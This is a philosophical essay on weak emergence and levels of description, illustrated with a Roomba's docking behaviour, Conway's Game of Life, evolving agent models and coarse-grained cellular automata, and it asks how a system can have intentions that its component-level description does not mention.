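# Weak Emergence and Levels of Description: How a System Can Have Intentions That Its Low-Level Description Does Not Mention

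## Two descriptions of one system

A system's behaviour is weakly emergent if it follows from what the parts do, but an observer would not expect it from them or could derive it only by working through the steps. Flocking birds and traffic jams are the usual examples. The idea bears on the old question of how minds can have intentions. A complete account of a brain's neurons, or of a computer's circuits, does not mention intentions. Yet people say that the brain's owner, and sometimes the computer, intends things, and they may be right. Philosophers explain how both accounts can be true by distinguishing levels of description, and the distinction is easiest to see in a machine much simpler than a brain.

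A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner sold by iRobot, stops vacuuming halfway across a carpet, turns left and drives towards its charging dock. iRobot (2015) published a specification of the numbers that anyone can read from a Roomba through its serial port. One sixteen-bit number holds the battery's voltage in millivolts, and another holds its remaining charge in milliamp-hours. An eight-bit number holds the infrared code reaching the receiver, which is 164 for one of the dock's two homing beams, 168 for the other and 172 for both at once. Two more numbers count how far each wheel has turned. In these terms, the charge falls, the infrared number goes from 0 to 168, the right wheel's count begins to climb faster than the left wheel's, and the machine turns left. Somebody could extend this description down to the voltage on every transistor, until it left out nothing about the parts.

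A shorter description is that the robot is going to recharge. This seems true, and it is useful because anyone who knows it will keep the doorway clear. But the first description was complete, and it did not include the word "recharge".

Engineers move freely between the two vocabularies. *Method of docking an autonomous robot*, an iRobot patent (Mass, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), describes photodiodes and coded beams modulated at 38 kilohertz, and then what happens when the robot "wants or needs to dock". The company's specification likewise calls command 143 "Seek Dock", although the robot receives only the number.

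Much of the puzzle comes from the word "complete". A description can be complete in the sense that it settles every fact about the parts, and everything that depends on those facts, without being complete in the sense that it contains every true sentence about the system. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, the philosopher Christian List (2022) allows that lower-level facts may determine a higher-level fact that appears in no lower-level inventory of the world. The field's technical terms exist largely to distinguish these two senses of completeness.

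### The basic concepts

List defines a level of description as a system of concepts and categories for describing the world. Each level lets its users draw some distinctions but not others. The component level describes a system through its parts and their interactions, which for the Roomba means voltages, stored numbers and motor currents. The behavioural level describes what the whole system does in its surroundings, including what it would do in other circumstances.

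In the design that Mass and colleagues describe, the dock emits a diffuse infrared signal in all directions, in addition to its homing beams. A robot that meets this signal while vacuuming turns away to avoid knocking the dock out of place. A robot that is looking for the dock can respond to the same signal by circling until it finds the homing beams. Saying that a robot is "going to recharge" therefore describes more than its path across the carpet, because it also implies what the robot would do if someone moved the dock or if the battery were full.

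A microstate is the exact state of all the parts at a moment. The voltage and charge numbers alone, with 65,536 possible values each, allow about 4.3 billion combinations. A macrostate is a state of the whole that many different microstates can share, such as "low on charge with a homing beam in view". Coarse-graining means grouping microstates into macrostates and ignoring the differences within each group.

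The specification assigns seven infrared codes to the Roomba 600's dock, one for each combination of the two homing beams and a third signal that iRobot calls the force field. In six of the seven (164, 165, 168, 169, 172 and 173), at least one homing beam is present. Grouping those six together, and grouping 161 (force field alone) with 0 (nothing received), gives a coarser description with just two states, "homing beam in view" and "no homing beam in view". Mathematicians call the rule behind such a grouping an equivalence relation. It places every item in exactly one class, and the coarser description distinguishes between classes but not between members of the same class.

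Supervenience is the relation in which no difference at the higher level is possible without some difference at the lower level. Suppose two Roombas match in every microscopic detail, and their rooms do too. Then it cannot be that one is going to recharge while the other is merely wandering about. (The rooms have to match because the behavioural level takes in the surroundings.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives a stricter formulation, due to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim: whatever has a higher-level property F also has some lower-level property G such that, necessarily, anything with G has F. List writes the relation as a function,

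s : W → W′,

where W is the set of possible worlds as the lower level describes them and W′ the set as the higher level describes them. The function sends each lower-level world to exactly one higher-level world, and every higher-level world has at least one lower-level world behind it, its realizer.

Many different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level property, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Mass and colleagues note that radio, magnetic fields or ultrasound could replace the infrared. An older example is Elsie, a wheeled "tortoise" that the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built in the late 1940s from a phototube, two vacuum-tube amplifiers and some relays, with no stored numbers. Elsie moved around near a lighted hutch until its battery ran low, then went in to recharge. According to Walter, a weak battery lowered the gain of the amplifiers, so bright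 light no longer set off the circuit that steered the machine away. Elsie and the Roomba have almost no components in common, but "going to recharge" describes what both do.

Multiple realizability often accompanies supervenience, but List keeps it out of the definition, since a higher-level state could in principle have just one realizer.

The last basic term, reduction, means deriving higher-level statements from lower-level ones using definitions or laws that link the two vocabularies. List models it as translation. One language reduces to another if a function maps each sentence of the first to an equivalent sentence of the second and preserves logical properties such as negation and consistency. "A homing beam is in view" translates easily as "the infrared number is 164, 165, 168, 169, 172 or 173." "The robot is going to recharge" is much harder to translate, because a translation that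 covered infrared robots, ultrasonic robots and Elsie would need a very long list with no obvious end. A well-known argument against reduction starts from this difficulty.

### Levels, sizes and parts

The two descriptions of the Roomba are about the same object, in the same room, at the same time. The word "level" is misleading here because it suggests the floors of a building, with small things at the bottom and big things at the top.

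Carl Craver, in *Levels* (2015), distinguishes uses of the word "level" by asking what kind of item is being ranked, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items on the same level. If the items are objects ranked by size, a louse and a whale are on different levels, even though the louse can attach itself to the whale. If they are ranked by composition, a wheel is at a lower level than the robot that contains it. In the case that matters here, the items are properties of a single thing. Craver gives the example of computers, where theories of the hardware, the algorithm and the computation apply different predicates to the same system.

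The component level describes the robot in terms of all its parts together and how they are organized. The speed of one wheel alone does not determine where the robot is going.

Craver also borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Churchland, who found an explanation of microwave ovens in a Betty Crocker cookbook. According to the cookbook, the molecules rub against one another and the friction heats the soup. This explanation treats heat as a separate thing that the molecular motion produces, but the soup's temperature consists in the energy of that motion. It would be the same mistake to look inside the Roomba for its going to recharge as a separate, later step that the numbers produce.

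Philosophers disagree about whether levels form a single ladder. In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed six levels, each with its own science: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies. Kim objected that a slab of marble is not a higher-level entity than the smaller pieces of marble that make it up, and that a comprehensive scheme would have to branch like a tree. Craver adds that astrophysicists study far larger things than economists do, yet people don't consider astrophysics the higher-level science.

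List (2019), in *Levels*, takes up Kim's suggestion that one level is higher than another if it supervenes on the other but not vice versa. On this definition, some pairs of levels have no order. For example, grouping the infrared codes by whether the force field is present puts 161, 165, 169 and 173 in one group and 0, 164, 168 and 172 in the other. Codes 164 and 165 have the same homing beams but differ in the force field, while 161 and 165 both have the force field but differ in homing beams. Grouping by force field and grouping by homing beams are both coarser than the codes, but neither is coarser than the other. List calls this a partial ordering. Biology and geology are plausibly similar, both above physics but neither above the other.

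Levels in this sense are easy to create, and Robertson and Wilson (2024) object to them for that reason in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their collection on levels of explanation. Dropping a decimal place from a measurement creates a new level, but nobody learns anything from it. Robertson and Wilson are right about this, so pointing to a level of description is not an achievement in itself. The behavioural description of the Roomba is more useful than a rounded voltage because it explains things people want to know, such as why the Roomba stopped halfway across the carpet.

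Philosophers also dispute whether the world itself comes in levels. List thinks it would be a kind of miracle if a science divided into levels worked so well and nothing in reality corresponded to the division. John Heil, whom List cites as a critic, replies that this infers the structure of the world from the structure of our language. *Looking for Levels* concludes that realists about levels will have to seriously revise their view. One can hold that a single robot falls under two systems of concepts without settling this dispute.

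### From Mill to weak emergence

The idea that wholes have properties of a different kind from those of their parts goes back at least to Aristotle, but the modern debate starts with John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* in 1843. Mill distinguished two ways in which causes act together. In the mechanical way, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, as when two forces add up. In the chemical way, the joint effect is not a sum. For example, zinc and hydrogen chloride react to form zinc chloride, which has properties that neither of them had. In 1875 George Henry Lewes called the additive effects "resultant" and the others "emergent". Emergence is very common by this test, and docking qualifies because it is not the sum of what the battery, the receiver and the wheels do separately.

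C. D. Broad set a much harder test in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. He still thought the parts and their arrangement "completely determined" the property, meaning that it recurs whenever they do. So Broad had already separated being determined from being deducible. He thought a brute law of nature linked the parts to the property, a law of a kind that his contemporary Samuel Alexander said we must accept with "natural piety".

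Broad's most famous illustration is a "mathematical archangel" who knows everything about the structure and workings of the physical world and can perform any calculation. According to the survey article *Emergence*, Broad held that even this being could not predict the experiences that colours cause in us. He also counted the behaviour of chemical compounds as emergent, but conceded that science might one day overturn this. Quantum mechanics soon did, by explaining chemical bonding from the late 1920s. Molecular biology later did something similar for life, and emergence went out of fashion.

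Reduction replaced it as the main topic. Ernest Nagel, whose work on reduction Robertson and Wilson call highly influential, treated it as a kind of derivation. In his account, the laws of one science follow from the laws of another, together with statements that link the terms the second science lacks to terms it has. The standard example is temperature. The mechanics of molecules has no such term, so deriving the laws of gases from it requires a statement that links a gas's temperature to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules.

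Interest in emergence revived from the 1970s onward, partly because scientists had begun to study complex systems and partly because arguments from multiple realizability had weakened the case for reduction. The word came to be used in two different senses, which David Chalmers distinguished in 2006. Strong emergence is Broad's kind, in which the low-level facts determine the high-level ones, but nobody could deduce the high-level truths from the low-level ones even in principle. Weak emergence requires only that the high-level behaviour be unexpected, though authors disagree about the exact condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead classes emergence as weak if it is compatible with physicalism and strong if it is not. Physicalism is the thesis that physical phenomena wholly constitute and determine everything in nature.

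Nobody thinks the Roomba's docking is strongly emergent. Engineers worked out in advance how the beams and the turning rules would bring it home.

### Three questions about a higher-level property

The robot's trip to its dock stands in here for a harder case, intention, which is easily confused with intentionality. An intention is a commitment to act, or the aim with which someone does something. Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that the dock is under the window has intentionality because it is about the dock, but it is not an intention, since it commits nobody to going there. An intention to recharge has both features. One might argue that the number 168 in the Roomba's memory is about a beam of light, and so has a simple form of intentionality, without granting that the Roomba intends anything. We can't tell from the patent's phrase "wants or needs" whether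 it does, since engineers often talk like that for convenience.

It helps to separate three questions about intention, as about the Roomba's going to recharge. The first is whether the parts fix the property. For the Roomba they do, provided the parts include the dock and the room. Broad would have said that the parts fix even those properties he thought no one could ever deduce.

Even if the parts fix the property, it may not be definable in the vocabulary of the parts, because that depends on what the vocabulary can express. The six infrared codes define "homing beam in view" well enough for one model of robot, but they don't help define it for Elsie.

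Someone who has the concept of recharging can work out from the parts that the Roomba is going to recharge. With the program, a plan of the room and enough patience, an engineer could calculate that the Roomba will end up on its dock, with the battery current changing from negative to positive, and would recognize this as a trip to recharge. Someone with the same information but without the concept could predict every turn of the wheels and never conclude that the Roomba is going to recharge.

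## What makes emergence weak

Philosophers who write about weak emergence generally agree that someone could in principle calculate the high-level behaviour from the parts, as an engineer could for the Roomba. They disagree about what else weak emergence requires, and the same simple example counts as weakly emergent under one of the best-known definitions but not under another.

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the low level. He offers this as a first approximation, and it doesn't specify who must find those truths unexpected. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence.

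In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defines the term without reference to surprise. He considers a system S whose parts change according to a rule, the microdynamic D. The outcome may also depend on external conditions. In a closed, deterministic system, the only external condition is the starting state. In an open system, the external conditions also include whatever enters or leaves, and in an indeterministic system, every chance event. A macrostate P of S is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive P from D and the external conditions, but only by simulation. To simulate S is to apply D to the starting state and then to each resulting state in turn, checking at each stage whether P has come about.

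A strongly emergent phenomenon will probably also be weakly emergent on Chalmers's definitions, since people seldom expect what they cannot deduce. Bedau's definition of weak emergence excludes anything that cannot be deduced, because it requires that a derivation exist. Broad's archangel could not work out certain properties of wholes. Bedau imagines a similar being, a "Laplacian supercalculator", who can work out every weakly emergent macrostate much faster than we can, but still has to go through the steps.

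### Gliders and the R pentomino

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, which runs without further input once someone has set it up. It uses an unlimited grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Computer scientists call systems of this kind cellular automata.

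Five living cells in the right arrangement form a glider. Here are its first four steps, with # for a living cell:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

At each step two cells die, two come alive and three stay alive. No cell moves, but at step 4 the original shape is back, one cell further down and one further to the right. Since the rule is the same everywhere on the grid, the same thing must happen every four steps. So we know, without computing the steps in between, that at step 4,000,000 the glider will be a million cells away along the diagonal.

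Chalmers uses gliders as a clear case of weak emergence. Someone who knew only the birth-death rule would hardly expect travelling shapes, although they follow from the rule and the starting arrangement. But on Bedau's definition, the motion of a lone glider is not weakly emergent, because one can derive it without running a simulation.

Bedau's example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five cells. He asks whether it grows forever. Some Life patterns do, such as the glider gun, which keeps producing new gliders. The R pentomino is much less orderly. After 100 steps it consists of five square blocks that never change, a "traffic light" that flips between two positions, a glider and some unstable clusters. It settles only after 1,103 steps, and the debris it leaves behind fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out that it stops growing is to run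 it, so Bedau counts the limit on its growth as weakly emergent.

The qualification "as far as anyone knows" is needed because Bedau has no proof that a shorter route doesn't exist. He points out that Life patterns can act as logic gates, and that Conway proved that enough of these gates can form a universal computer. It follows from the undecidability of the halting problem that no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever stabilize. But this doesn't rule out a shortcut for any particular pattern. For the R pentomino, the only evidence is that nobody has found one, which Bedau regards as good empirical support.

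The derivation needs simulation, but simulation alone is not enough. Running the rule cannot establish that nothing new will happen after step 1,103, because there is always another step to run. To establish that, someone has to recognize the remaining patterns as blocks, traffic lights and gliders moving away, and reason about how those behave.

Watching many runs can also reveal general laws. Bedau says a pattern has property G if, within 100 steps, it produces a glider that lasts at least twelve steps. He shows one random field of cells in which a glider was forming by step 26, and another that had produced none by step 115. Most random fields have G. By running enough of them, we can measure the proportion k that do, and state the law that a random field has G with probability k. Nobody knows how to derive this law from the birth-death rule without observing runs.

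### A population that adjusts its mutation rate

Bedau's other case, a model devised by Norman Packard, is closer to biology. Simple agents live in a two-dimensional world with a supply of resources. An agent's genes determine how it responds to what is near it. Agents that find enough resources survive and reproduce, and their offspring's genes sometimes mutate. The program controls only these local events and contains no instruction about how the population should evolve.

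In early experiments the researchers fixed the mutation rate themselves. When the rate was well below a transition band between about 0.001 and 0.01, the whole population tended to get stuck on one strategy. When it was well above the band, the gene pool became a constantly changing mixture of unrelated strategies. The agents gathered resources best at rates just below the transition. Bedau explains this as a balance between what he calls memory and innovation, because a population has to keep strategies that work while also trying new ones.

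To test the idea, the researchers gave each agent an extra gene that set its own mutation rate and could itself mutate. As a control, they let these genes drift at random, and the rates showed no consistent trend. When natural selection acted on the genes, the rates fell. In a typical run, they were high for the first 20,000 steps, dropped over the next 20,000, and then stayed near the critical band. As the rates fell, the population left less food uneaten.

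In a harsher test, the researchers scrambled all the behavioural genes of every living agent at step 333,333, erasing whatever the population had learned. Uneaten resources rose sharply, and the average mutation rate did the same soon afterwards. By the time the mutation rate peaked, the agents had already recovered much of their efficiency. Uneaten resources and the mutation rate eventually returned to their earlier levels.

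This is good evidence for the balance hypothesis. The experimenters predicted the rise before they saw it, using a hypothesis about the whole population, stated in terms of its mutation rate and efficiency, that they had formed by watching earlier runs. Their prediction is compatible with the rise being derivable "only by simulation", because Bedau's definition restricts only derivations from the microdynamic, and they had not derived the rise from the rules for individual agents. He thinks that laws of this kind, which people can discover and use without tracing them back to the parts, give weakly emergent phenomena their autonomy.

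### Whether a faster algorithm is a shortcut

Bedau borrows a rough test for whether a system must be simulated, which is whether the work of predicting it grows in proportion to how far ahead one looks. Some Life patterns fail this test. *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (Gosper, 1984) describes an algorithm for running cellular automata, known to programmers as Hashlife, that speeds up as it runs and loses no information.

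Hashlife works because an influence in Life spreads by at most one cell per step. The contents of an 8-by-8 square therefore determine what its central 4-by-4 square will contain two steps later, whatever lies outside. Likewise, a square 1,024 cells wide determines its central 512-by-512 square 256 steps ahead. Hashlife builds the results for large squares from the results for small ones and stores them all. When an identical square appears again, even elsewhere on the grid or at a different time, the program looks up the result. For repetitive patterns such as the glider gun, the gain in speed is sometimes exponential. For chaotic patterns, Hashlife can be slower than an ordinary simulation, because few squares repeat and it still has to store its results.

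Bedau could reply that Hashlife is itself a simulation. Every answer it stores derives from applying the birth-death rule once to some small square, and the program skips only the repetitions. Hashlife does well on the glider gun because the gun repeats. That repetition also makes the gun a poor example of weak emergence, since anyone can deduce its future from its period.

The reply is less convincing for large computing machines made of guns and other standard parts. Hashlife can exploit the repeated parts, yet nobody can tell in advance what such a machine will compute. Bedau's definition doesn't settle whether Hashlife is then simulating the machine or taking a shortcut. He allows in a note that the condition could be stricter or looser.

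### Predictable macrostates above unpredictable microstates

Hashlife tracks every cell, but most forecasts need less detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld asked what becomes predictable if we ignore some of the detail.

They used the simplest cellular automata, in which the cells form a single row and each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Each cell is black or white, so three cells have eight possible combinations. A rule sets the next state for each combination, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered by Stephen Wolfram from 0 to 255. Wolfram thought that most of the complicated ones were computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn the automaton's state after a million steps is to compute a million steps or do an equivalent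 amount of work.

Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and chose a function P that assigns each block a single coarse state. They then looked for a second automaton B, running on the coarse states alone, that would match the original automaton A:

P(Aᴺᵗ(a)) = Bᵗ(P(a)),

for every starting row a and every number of coarse steps t. In words, running the detailed system and then coarse-graining the result must give the same answer as coarse-graining first and running the simpler system. The match has to be exact. With blocks of four cells there are 65,534 ways to sort the blocks into two classes, leaving out the two trivial ways that put everything in one class, and the researchers checked them all.

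Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four of Wolfram's complexity classes. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. The letter leaves open whether these rules are special or the computers were too slow, but in a longer account of the project, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspect the latter.

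Rule 146 shows the benefit of a coarse description. Its cells flicker in a way that looks random. But if the cells are grouped in threes, and a block counts as black only if all three of its cells are black, the blocks obey rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black a step earlier. Solid black stretches therefore shrink from both ends. Without running a simulation, we can predict that a stretch of ten black blocks with white on either side will be gone in five coarse steps, or fifteen of the original ones. The detail that the coarse description omits still affects the cells. When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small segment of the starting row, the disturbance spread without limit, but no trace of it appeared in the coarse description.

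The cellular automaton rule 184 is a crude model of one-lane traffic. A black cell is a car, and a car moves right if the next cell is empty. Dividing the cells into pairs and counting the cars in each gives three coarse states, which roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam.

Some of the results are less impressive than the total of 240 suggests. Rule 146 may be irreducible, but nobody had proved it. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that researchers had proved irreducible, and the simple rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld found above it is nearly trivial. It only distinguishes the five-cell sequence 01010 from everything else, and the future is easy to predict at that level because 01010 can appear in the starting row under rule 110 but never afterwards. They could also merge some blocks whose differences had no effect on what happened later, from 6 of the 128 possible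 blocks of seven cells to 1,131 of the 4,096 blocks of twelve, but those mergers keep all of rule 110's long-term complexity. To get a case that was both proven and non-trivial, they had to construct one. Each cell has a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, and one can predict the digits while ignoring the letters.

Even so, the finding shows that a system whose parts are unpredictable can still be predictable at a higher level. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, likewise argues that computational irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. Bedau's definition is compatible with this because it applies to one macrostate at a time. To confirm that blocks under rule 146 follow rule 128, a computer has to check only the 512 possible rows of nine cells, for three steps each. After that, the fate of a solid black stretch can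 be worked out without simulation, so it is not weakly emergent, though the exact pattern of cells around it may well be. Similarly, someone's exact brain state an hour from now could be practically impossible to predict, even though we can be fairly confident that they will be on the train they intend to catch.

### Degrees of emergence, and the problem of noise

If there is no sharp line between simulation and shortcuts, it is natural to treat emergence as a matter of degree. The philosopher Paul Hovda does this by measuring how much simulation a derivation requires. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, calls this the most precise definition of amounts of weak emergence he knows, but does not commit himself to it. A lone glider needs four steps of simulation and the R pentomino needs 1,103, each with a little reasoning, and the measure can compare them without a threshold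 for what counts as emergent. However, the measure may vary with the system of rules for making derivations, since one system may allow in a single line what takes many steps in another.

Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, looks instead for a firm boundary in the theory of computation. He uses a theorem by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about a collection of simple automata. At each step, a global rule counts how many automata are in each state and uses the counts to decide whether to broadcast a 0 or a 1 to all of them, which determines how they change next. Some global rules treat all the states alike, for example "broadcast 0 if every state has the same number of automata, and otherwise 1". The future of a system with such a rule can be predicted quickly. If a rule singles out particular states by name, prediction is in general PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard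 as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

Huneman concludes that the difference between processes with shortcuts and processes without them is objective, in the way that mathematical facts are. I think this is nearly right, but it assumes that PSPACE-complete problems lack fast solutions, which nobody has proved. Huneman's fallback claim, that a class of easier problems called NP is strictly smaller than PSPACE, is also unproved. If the assumption is false, the boundary is in a different place, but it is still a mathematical fact and not a fact about us.

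Huneman also thinks that processes emerge, not patterns. Take a row of cells that alternate between 1 and 0, with a rule that makes every cell flip at each step. The row's state at step n depends only on whether n is odd or even, so it can be predicted without simulating the earlier steps. The same blinking pattern can also be the final state of a model in which agents imitate their neighbours and settle into local customs, where simulation may be the only way to predict it. Since the pattern is identical in both cases, Huneman holds that whether it counts as emergent depends on the process that produced it.

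All these definitions count some noise as emergent. A cellular automaton can run for thousands of steps and end in a random-looking state. If only simulation could reveal exactly which state, Bedau's condition holds, though most people wouldn't call that emergence. Huneman would separate interesting processes from noisy ones with filters that other researchers designed to pick out regular regions and moving particles in an automaton. He accepts that some noise may get through.

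Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds a second condition to Bedau's. The macrostate must also be algorithmically compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of every cell. But "the R pentomino after 500 steps", together with the birth-death rule, is a short and complete description of a very messy grid. The condition therefore excludes a messy grid that started out messy but still admits one that grew from a simple start. In 1997, Bedau himself accepted that weak emergence is common and wrote that finding the interesting cases is a job for science.

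### Whether weak emergence is only in the mind

Chalmers (1990) wrote in *Thoughts on emergence*, which he posted to an internet discussion group as a graduate student, that "Emergence is a psychological property." Whether people call something emergent depends partly on how interesting they find it and partly on how hard they find it to deduce. He borrowed an example from Douglas Hofstadter, a computer system that becomes overloaded at about 35 users although nobody wrote that number into the design. One of his suggestions was that a property is emergent if it is interesting and was not among the designer's goals. A Roomba's docking might amaze a child, but it is not emergent by that test because its designers intended it.

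Bedau's definition faces a related charge. According to Berenstain, the philosopher Jessica Wilson objects that needing a simulation is a fact about knowledge, and is compatible with the macrostate being nothing over and above the parts. (Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, looks for higher-level features with causal efficacy of their own, and Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, defends a modest sort of downward causation, but both belong to the dispute about whether intentions cause anything.)

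In his 2008 paper, Bedau considers three reasons for thinking that weak emergence is just in the mind. It may seem merely epistemological compared with a kind of emergence that has irreducible powers over the parts. People may call things emergent only because they do not yet know a simpler explanation. And complexity may be relative to human abilities. He replies that weak emergence is a feature of the network of causes itself. In some systems, the macrostate results from many local interactions, and any complete explanation has to trace them, which he calls "crawling the causal web". A better mind would still have to trace these interactions, though it could do so faster.

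I think this answers the worry about human abilities well. Nobody can arrange a prime number of objects in a rectangle with more than one row and more than one column, but that doesn't make primality depend on the mind. The answer to the worry about ignorance is weaker in practice. For particular cases like the R pentomino, the lack of a shortcut is a conjecture, so people who call it weakly emergent could be wrong, though their error wouldn't make weak emergence subjective. Wilson's complaint remains, because the lack of a shortcut, even if objective, is a fact about derivations. Bedau can accept this and reply that he never promised more, since he wanted a kind of emergence that adds nothing mysterious to the world.

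An observer does contribute one thing, the choice of macrostate. Israeli and Goldenfeld note that which details are redundant depends on what one wants the coarse description to capture. After the observer has chosen a macrostate, whether a shortcut exists does not depend on the observer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, made a different complaint in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*. He objected to people offering "emergence" as the explanation, though he accepted saying that something emerges from a process if a specific model of the process follows. He proposed deleting the word to see whether any information was lost. "Intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "intelligence is a product of neurons firing", and the listener learns just as much.

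This is correct as a point about explanation. Being told that the R pentomino's limit is emergent doesn't help anyone understand why it stops growing. But Bedau's term also classifies macrostates by how one can derive them. "The R pentomino's limit is weakly emergent" would be false if someone found a formula that gave the answer directly, so deleting the term does lose information. The classification also excludes some cases, such as the lone glider and Huneman's blinking row. Chalmers's definition is more open to the criticism, because calling something weakly emergent in his sense mostly means that somebody did not expect it.

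### Deriving a property and having a word for it

The birth-death rule does not mention gliders, but anyone can define a glider in terms of cells, as one of sixteen arrangements of five living cells (four phases for each of four directions) surrounded by dead cells. The R pentomino's limit is also easy to express, as a number that the count of living cells never exceeds. Bedau considers the limit weakly emergent because of the work it takes to derive. His definition also requires a kind of expressibility, since every macrostate must be a structural property that the microstates wholly constitute.

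The Roomba's trip to its dock is the reverse case. It is comparatively easy to derive, but hard to define in component terms that would also cover Elsie. Bedau touches on this problem in a note, saying that the structural definitions of some "supple" macrostates might be infinitely long, but his definition of weak emergence does not depend on their length. Somebody could therefore prove that a person's intention is weakly emergent from the firing of neurons and still not know whether it can be defined in terms of neurons.

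## Determined by the parts but not definable in their terms

Whether a property is definable in terms of the parts depends largely on what the definition may contain. A row of 300 lamps, each either on or off, has 2³⁰⁰ microstates, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The microstate determines whether at least half the lamps are on, since that cannot change without a change in at least one lamp.

Suppose the definition has to be a plain list of sufficient cases, written using only the units' names, "on", "off", "and" and "or". It might begin "units 1 to 150 are on, or units 1 to 149 and unit 151 are on". The list has to cover every microstate with exactly 150 units on. A case that covers one of these microstates must name all 150 of those units as on, because if it left one out, it would also cover a microstate with only 149 on. But a case that names those 150 covers no other microstate with exactly 150 on.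 The list therefore needs a separate case for every way of choosing 150 units out of 300, which comes to about 9 × 10⁸⁸ cases. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so there would be almost a billion cases for each atom.

In a vocabulary that includes counting, the definition takes one line: "the number of units that are on is at least 150." It can also be short without number words. A circuit built from "and", "or" and "not" can keep a running total of the units using only a few thousand of these operations. The plain list is so long because it cannot store an intermediate result and reuse it.

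If a system has finitely many microstates and the vocabulary can describe each of them, every property that the microstate fixes can be defined by listing the microstates that have it. For the 300 units, though, almost none of these properties has a definition short enough to fit in a long novel. There are about 10 to the power of 6 × 10⁸⁹ such properties, one for each set of microstates, but an alphabet of 100 symbols allows only about 10 to the power of two million texts of up to a million characters, the length of a long novel. Almost all of the properties are arbitrary collections of microstates that nobody would want to name. The properties people talk about, such as "at least half are on", tend to be among the rare exceptions.

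### More sets of worlds than sentences

If there are infinitely many possible states, the plain list may never end, and then it isn't a sentence. Christian List bases an argument on this, using his account of levels as languages.

List defines a language as a set of sentences in which every sentence has a negation and some sets of sentences are consistent while others are not. Each language has its own worlds, and a world settles whether each sentence of its language is true and nothing further. Let L be the language of physics, with worlds W, and L′ the language of psychology, with worlds W′. Let s be the supervenience function from W to W′.

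Reducing psychology to physics would take a translation f from L′ to L. Pick a psychological sentence φ, for example "Anna intends to catch the train", and gather all the physical worlds in which things are such that she does. This set is the supervenience base of φ. A physical sentence translates φ if it is true in every world in the base and in no others. In symbols,

[f(φ)] = s⁻¹([φ]),

where square brackets stand for the set of worlds in which a sentence is true, and s⁻¹ gathers the physical worlds that s sends into a given set.

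Supervenience guarantees that the base exists. To determine whether any physical sentence picks it out, List makes two assumptions. The first is that there are infinitely many physical worlds, because the laws of nature allow infinitely many starting conditions. The second is that the physical language is countable, meaning that its sentences can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. English and the standard logical languages are countable.

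There are then more sets of worlds than sentences, by Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. Let w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on be an endless sequence of different worlds, and let D be the set of those worlds wₙ in which sentence n is false. Sentence 1 does not pick out D, because w₁ is in D exactly when sentence 1 is false there. Every other sentence fails in the same way. Adding a new sentence for D doesn't help, since one can repeat the construction and get another set that has no sentence. The sets of worlds are in fact uncountable, so all but countably many of them have no sentence.

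List concludes that supervenience does not imply reducibility, and that higher-level descriptions can be translated into lower-level ones only in exceptional cases. In his 2019 paper, he writes that it would be a "cosmic coincidence" if the levels of different sciences lined up so well that every supervenience base could be expressed by a lower-level sentence.

### From most sets to a particular word

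The argument proves that supervenience does not guarantee a definition, but it is much less clear that anything follows about a particular word such as "intention".

The language of psychology is also countable, so only countably many bases need a physical sentence, and there are enough physical sentences for all of them. Whether the sentences match the bases depends on which bases they are, and psychological terms don't pick out sets of physical worlds at random. The same kind of counting shows that almost all real numbers have no finite description, but π has one, and so does every other number that anyone has singled out. Temperature is a closer comparison. A gas has infinitely many possible states and the language of mechanics is countable, yet the temperature of an ordinary gas can be defined in terms of molecular motion. The counting argument applies to temperature and intention in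 exactly the same way, so it can't establish whether they differ in being physically definable.

List's remark about coincidence still has some merit. People developed the vocabularies of physics and psychology for different purposes, so if every psychological sentence had a physical translation, that would need an explanation. This is a reason not to assume that translations exist, which is weaker than a reason to think they don't.

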